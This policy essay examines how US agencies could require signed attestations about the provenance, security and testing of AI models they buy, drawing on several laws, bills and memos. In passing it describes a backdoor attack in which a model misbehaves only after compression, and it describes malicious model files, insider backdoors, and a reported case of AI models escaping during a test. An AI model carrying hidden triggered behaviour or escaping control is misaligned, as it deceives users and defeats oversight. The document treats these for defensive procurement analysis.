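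Both operations produce a file with a new hash, so the original developer's signature no longer matches. The developer's test results may not apply to the new file either. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can publish a model that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves after a user compresses it with common tools. An honest developer could have tested the full-precision version thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

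However, merging is much easier to check than training. An inspector with the parent files and the recipe can repeat the merge above in minutes, and with the same software should get exactly the same file. Simple rounding can be checked the same way, but some compression methods also require the sample data the original user chose. A company that merges or compresses a model can therefore offer technical proof of its own stage by publishing the hashes of the input files, the recipe and the hash of the result.

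The weak point is the parent models, from which other models are derived. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used information from uploaders to trace family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found sprawling lines of descent, with documentation that tended to get shorter and more formulaic from parent to child. Licenses often became more permissive, in many cases breaching the parent's license. The trees depend on uploaders naming the parent correctly.

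Repeated merging makes this worse. A model at the end of five rounds of merging can have 2⁵ = 32 different ancestors at the top of its tree. If each has a 90% chance of adequate records, and these chances are independent, the chance that all 32 do is

0.9³² ≈ 3%

Many merges share ancestors, so the real figure is often better. An agency should still be wary of a product whose base model is a merge of merges by anonymous uploaders, because nobody can sign an attestation for that model and a company could usually start from one of its documented ancestors instead.

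### An agency's own download

If an agency downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, no one has to attest to it under the common form, because the model is free and publicly available. If the agency fine-tunes the model, the result is arguably agency-developed software, which is also exempt. In both cases the agency is its own integrator and has to do the work under PW.4.4 itself.

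The first risk is malicious code that runs when a user opens the model file. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious payloads, including one that gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded it. A year later, ReversingLabs found two more that got past the site's scanner, partly because they were packed in an unusual way. These were a tiny fraction of the models on the site, but a single one can compromise an employee's computer.

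An agency can largely eliminate this risk without a signature from anyone by accepting only file formats that store numbers and no code. It should also refuse any program the uploader bundles with the model. To guard against a substituted file, it should check the developer's signature rather than rely on the download page, since Hugging Face had a break-in in July 2026.

Testing is more expensive, and many agencies lack the staff to do it. But if 40 agencies download the same file, one of them could test it and publish the results with the file's hash, and the other 39 would need to test only their own instructions and settings. CAISI would be a natural choice to do the shared testing. The agencies would still have to agree on who updates the results and pays for the next round of tests.

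The original developer could help by publishing a signed statement with the weights. The threat of triple damages would be weak because the developer isn't selling anything to the agency, but outside researchers could check the statement if it were specific.

### A product whose base model is secret

Some vendors describe a product as "our proprietary AI" without naming the underlying model. Testing is then the only arrangement that works at first, because the buyer doesn't know whose attestation to ask for or which published test results apply.

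A buyer can try to identify a model's ancestor by comparing its weights with those of known models or, if the weights are unavailable, by comparing answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that checks whether a model agrees with a suspected parent significantly more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the true descendants, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were in fact descendants.

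A negative result leaves more doubt. Suppose the buyer thinks there is an even chance that the product descends from a particular model, and the test detects 85% of descendants. Ignoring false alarms, a negative result lowers the chance to

(0.5 × 0.15)/(0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5) ≈ 13%

Those models had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than many commercial models have. The test can only check parent models that the buyer thinks to include, and a vendor's filters and instructions would also alter the answers.

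It is far easier to require the vendor to name the base models it uses. "This product uses these base models and no others" is an ideal statement to sign because the vendor controls the facts and its engineers all know whether it is true. A false statement would leave evidence in the company's files and bills, and any employee could report it. The March draft's disclosure rule was useful for this reason, though an agency would do better to require the list before it awards the contract, when it can still choose another vendor.

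### Joining the statements together

Signing by stage seems the best general arrangement, but the separate statements are useful only if the agency can link them. Each one should give the hashes of the model the signer received and the model it passed on. If the developer's outgoing hash matches the integrator's incoming one, the agency knows that both statements concern the same file. A break in the chain of hashes shows where a stage has no statement. The integrator should assemble the chain and mark any missing stages, since it chose the base model and the agency is paying it.

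The objection to this arrangement is that every statement could be true and the product could still be bad. A developer might test its model with standing instructions to ask before sending any email. The integrator then shortens the instructions to save money, dropping that requirement, and tests only whether the assistant summarizes documents accurately. Neither party has made a false statement, but the assistant now sends emails without asking.

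To close this gap, an agency has to make one company test the complete product, with the real instructions, filters and connections in place, and repeat the test when any of them changes. Adding more signatures for individual stages won't close it. The company doing the testing should be the integrator, even if it trained none of the weights, because no other company has the whole product to test.

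## Attestation as a condition of federal purchase

An agency can require a developer or an integrator, in the contract, to sign statements like these, but no government-wide rule has required agencies to do so since January 2026, when OMB made the common form optional. Whether the government should require a signed statement before buying a model depends partly on what AI suppliers already have to declare.

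### What AI suppliers declare now

The table includes one bill that Congress hasn't passed and one accord that nobody can enforce.

| Instrument and status | Who declares | What | To whom | How often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act (law; details still to come) | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Left to a framework that the Pentagon must write | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon |
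| S. 5601 (bill; in committee in mid-October 2026) | AI contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon business, if they or their model's developer spend heavily on research | Security policies, protection of weights, and incidents | The Pentagon | With each bid, then at least every 90 days; within 72 hours for acute risks | At least the usual liability for false statements |
| OMB M-26-04 (in force until December 2027 unless OMB extends it) | Vendors of large language models | Use policy, model documentation, user guides and a feedback channel | The agency that is buying | With each offer; agencies should consider asking for updates | Loss of the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
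| White House accord (signed September 2026) | Six AI companies | Results of internal checks and outside audits | Each company's own board committee | No fixed schedule | None |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | The public and a state office | Yearly review; with each new model; usually within 15 days for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |

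Section 1513 could matter most for attestation because it covers what the common form leaves out. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines the covered technology to include source code, weights, training data and evaluation software. The Pentagon must write a security framework that addresses insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft, and add it to its contract rules. The framework must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's 800 series, which includes the generative AI profile, and build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

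CMMC is the Pentagon's program for checking how contractors protect sensitive government information. It combines self-assessments with outside assessments, and a senior official at each contractor must affirm compliance every year. If the Pentagon extends CMMC to AI models, it will create an attestation that covers model weights and training data.

This may take a long time. Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for a status update by June 16, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC began with the defense act for fiscal 2020 and wasn't final until autumn 2025. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of any requirement against the harm of slowing down AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect it to favor speed, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough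 outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on September 29, would move faster. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the Pentagon would have 180 days after enactment to issue regulations. Contractors would have to report how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains, and protect their models from theft and tampering. The bill would apply to contractors that spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or that use a model from a company that did. An integrator could therefore have to report on weights it has never held, which it could do honestly only by passing on the developer's statement.

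Banks explained his concern in an October letter to Hegseth and OMB. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he warned a malicious insider could steal model weights or insert a backdoor into a defense system. He cited a former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage in January, but he did not cite any new case at the Pentagon's AI suppliers.

Recertification every 90 days would improve on the common form, where one signature lasts until the company reports a change. It would still have been too slow for OpenAI's escapes in the summer of 2026. A company that certified its security on May 1 would not have had to recertify until July 30, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The duty to report incidents might have helped sooner, but its 72-hour deadline applies only to an "acute national security risk". The staff who saw the early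 warnings didn't think they needed to stop the test.

The White House accord has a similar weakness. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. They also promise to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, but the accord doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company's auditor reports to its board, so an agency that wants the findings would have to ask for them in its contract.

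California's law, which carries penalties, forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also requires their safety frameworks to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no standard for that protection. Basumallik and colleagues note that California and New York both chose to require transparency without setting performance thresholds. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Congress could still override such state laws, possibly through the next defense act.

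### Notice and correction

M-26-04 is the only one of these instruments that deals mainly with a model's output. It implements a July 2025 executive order that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Both requirements concern the model's behavior, and a vendor that promised to meet either one without exception would break that promise almost immediately.

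Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the vendor gives the agency documents before the sale and gives users a way to complain afterwards. For a riskier use, the agency can also ask about training, standing instructions, filters, bias tests, and any changes that a company between the developer and the buyer made to the model. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the weights. The agency can end the contract if the model violates one of the principles and the vendor refuses to correct the problem.

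The Pentagon turned this into contract language on October 20, 2026. Its templates give a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk. The templates also cover subcontractors that help provide the model. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) describes three attachments, one for choosing what to ask, one for the solicitation and one for the contract. Buying offices must apply the principles but can adapt the wording.

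This arrangement suits model behavior better than an attestation does. The vendor doesn't have to predict how the model will answer questions nobody has asked, and a bad answer leads to a repair instead of making a signed statement false. The agency only has to show that the vendor failed to fix a problem it had been told about, not prove what an executive knew.

But somebody has to notice the problem first. A user can report an answer that gets a historical date wrong. An official who reads one summary of a contract bid probably can't tell that the model has been favoring a particular bidder for months, and may see no sign of a backdoor that leaks a document. The deadline also allows harm to continue. If an assistant answers 10,000 questions each working day and gets one in 1,000 wrong in the same way, it will give another 150 bad answers before the contractor has to reply.

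Disputes are likely too, because people disagree about what counts as neutral. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor that runs its own bias test can choose one that its model passes, just as it can with a refusal test.

Notice and correction can replace a promise that a model will behave well, but not a statement about how the developer guarded the weights or assembled the data, because users will not report problems such as an administrator being able to copy the weights without a second person's involvement.

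### Reasons to require an attestation

Supporters often cite the government's buying power first. The Pentagon is the largest federal buyer of technology, and Axios' *AI+ Government* argues that its contract terms can become de facto rules well beyond the military. Crowell & Moring expects Section 1513 to have the same effect. A developer that reorganizes access to its model weights to win a defense contract will probably not run a second, looser system for everyone else.

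The argument is weaker where the government pays almost nothing. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (December 2025) reported that agencies could license leading models for $1 or less and that 43 had signed up. A developer that charges so little loses almost no revenue from these sales if it refuses to complete a demanding form. The False Claims Act is also a weaker deterrent, since triple damages on a $1 loss are $3, plus a penalty for each violation. The government might persuade a court that it lost more than the purchase price, but a company's lawyers would still worry less than they would about a $200 million Pentagon contract.

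A common form also gives buyers and suppliers a shared vocabulary. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes that contractors must now follow each agency's own requirements instead of one federal framework. If 43 agencies each wrote a form as long as CISA's, a developer would spend about 143 hours filling them in instead of three hours and twenty minutes. The answers would also be hard to compare, because one agency might ask about "secure storage" and another about "controlled access".

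Requiring a named signer also helps because an executive who has to sign will often ask the staff whether the statement is true, and may be the first senior person to do so. OpenAI's managers might have learned of the June warnings earlier if one of them had needed to sign that month. A signed statement also gives employees who know it is false something specific to report.

The last argument for attestations is that they cost little. Tim Mackey of Black Duck, which sells software security tools, makes it in SC Media's *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important Secure-by-Design concepts*. He concedes that attestations are "prone to gamesmanship" but calls them the least costly option above trusting the supplier. He adds that the old policy allowed agencies to ask for more, including outside assessments. This modest defense is fairly persuasive, because an agency can't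 inspect every supplier, and where it does inspect, the signed attestation gives the inspector a list of claims to test.

### OMB's objection

When OMB withdrew the attestation requirement for ordinary software in memorandum M-26-05, it objected to "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". It also complained that the policy had kept agencies from working out what assurance they needed for their own risks and had ignored insecure hardware. In OMB's view, no single method of checking security suits every agency.

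Part of this is convincing. A security engineer who spends a week matching old records to a form can't spend that time fixing security problems. Using one form for every system also means that a chatbot that answers questions about park opening hours faces the same requirements as one that summarizes intelligence reports. A company can also learn to satisfy the form by writing policies that match its wording, without becoming harder to attack.

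OMB didn't publish figures for the burden of attestation. Most of that burden probably comes from keeping the evidence that supports the signed form. For a frontier developer, most of that evidence is access logs, data manifests and test records that it needs anyway to run a secure company. If it doesn't have them, the work of creating them will also improve its security.

The memorandum is also narrower than its language suggests. OMB no longer requires every agency to ask for attestations, but agencies may still use the common form and require by contract that a producer supply a software bill of materials on request.

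The Pentagon has used that freedom to require more detail than the common form does. Under an instruction that took effect in September 2026, its offices must collect bills of materials for commercial software and assess the risks of outside components, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Teams that use AI to write or test software must also record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. The Pentagon's example supports OMB's claim that an agency can design its own requirements, but the Pentagon has far more specialists than most agencies, and a small agency left to design its own may not set any.

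### Few suppliers, small firms and false comfort

A requirement works only if the government is willing to refuse a supplier that can't meet it. Few companies make the most capable models, and the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements covered only eight technology companies. Another bill would narrow the choice further by stopping agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models. An official whose department already depends on one developer's model will be tempted to accept whatever attestation that developer signs.

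The government has turned away a leading developer, however. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the company objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic is contesting the decision in court. The dispute was about how the military could use the models, so it is poor evidence that weak security would lead the Pentagon to give up a model it wanted. It also suggests that vague promises in an attestation are risky for suppliers, because an official who wants to punish a supplier for some other reason can easily find a promise it has broken.

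Even an agency that wants to enforce attestations needs staff to read them. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the federal acquisition workforce just as the Pentagon's AI strategy gives it more power to waive rules. Without enough staff, a contracting officer can do little more than check that the form is signed.

*DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the broad wording of the Pentagon's October templates could lead officials to apply them unevenly and deter smaller contractors. An attestation would add a cost that barely depends on the size of the contract, so large developers might not object to a requirement that their smaller rivals can't afford to meet. If gathering the evidence costs $200,000, for example, that is 0.1% of a $200 million contract and 40% of a $500,000 one.

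S. 5601 avoids much of this with its $100 million threshold, but a saboteur can target a supplier below it. Signing by stage would help small integrators more, since each would need evidence only for its own work.

The objection about false comfort is the hardest to answer. An official with a signed form on file may test the model less carefully or stop asking about its behavior. Rep. Josh Gottheimer has a related concern that voluntary testing can't substitute for government oversight. His American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological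 weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying a model, unless the government missed its deadline. An executive order from June 2026 sets up only voluntary access and rules out mandatory licensing.

Direct government testing is better evidence about dangerous capabilities than a developer's signed statement could be. But the NSA would be testing what a model can do, and a 30-day review can't establish who has had access to the weights since training began. An agency that wants to know both needs the test and the attestation. To limit the false comfort agencies might take from an attestation, the form could state next to the signature what it doesn't cover, starting with how the model behaves.

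### Did software attestations improve security?

OMB calls the old process "unproven" and Mackey defends it, but neither cites data on whether it worked. Less than two years passed between the release of the common form and the end of the mandate, which is very little time for companies to change their practices and for those changes to affect how often intruders succeed.

The cases already described are weak evidence about whether suppliers that signed the common form became harder to break into. The Navy contractor's perfect score shows that a self-assessment can be badly wrong, while settlements like Illumina's may make other companies more careful.

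Measuring that would be difficult even with good records. Suppose intruders seriously compromise 2% of software suppliers a year, and attestation cuts this to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need to follow the following number of suppliers in each group for a year:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99)/(0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

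The suppliers would also have to be similar in other respects, which was hard to arrange under the old mandate because it covered everyone who sold software to an agency. The study is not feasible for frontier models, because with ten developers, five in each group, it would take about 460 years.

Requiring proof that a policy reduces break-ins would rule out every policy for model developers, including both attestations and the tailored requirements that OMB prefers. It is more practical to check whether the signed statements are true. For software, the government could have done this by inspecting a random sample. If inspectors had checked 50 attestations and found a false claim in 10, they could have estimated that 20% of all attestations contained one, with a likely range of 11% to 33%. There are few enough frontier developers that inspectors could visit all of them every year instead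 of sampling.

### A requirement worth trying

The objections are strongest against a broad form that every supplier must file with every agency and that nobody checks. The government could require attestations only from the developers of the most capable models it buys, and limit them to facts the developer controls, such as who can reach the weights, which datasets have a recorded source, and which version it tested. One office could keep a single statement for each model version for every agency to use. Inspectors would check a few claims from each developer every year, while notice and correction would cover problems with the model's answers. Because there is little evidence that attestations work, the rule should expire after a few years unless the inspections show that the statements are mostly true.

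Agencies would also need an option short of refusing a supplier. A developer might disclose that any of three administrators, acting alone, can still copy the weights, and the agency may have no comparable model to buy. The agency could use the model for public information but keep it away from personnel records and outside connections until the developer fixes the problem. The developer would then lose only some business by disclosing the gap, and would have a reason to fix it quickly.
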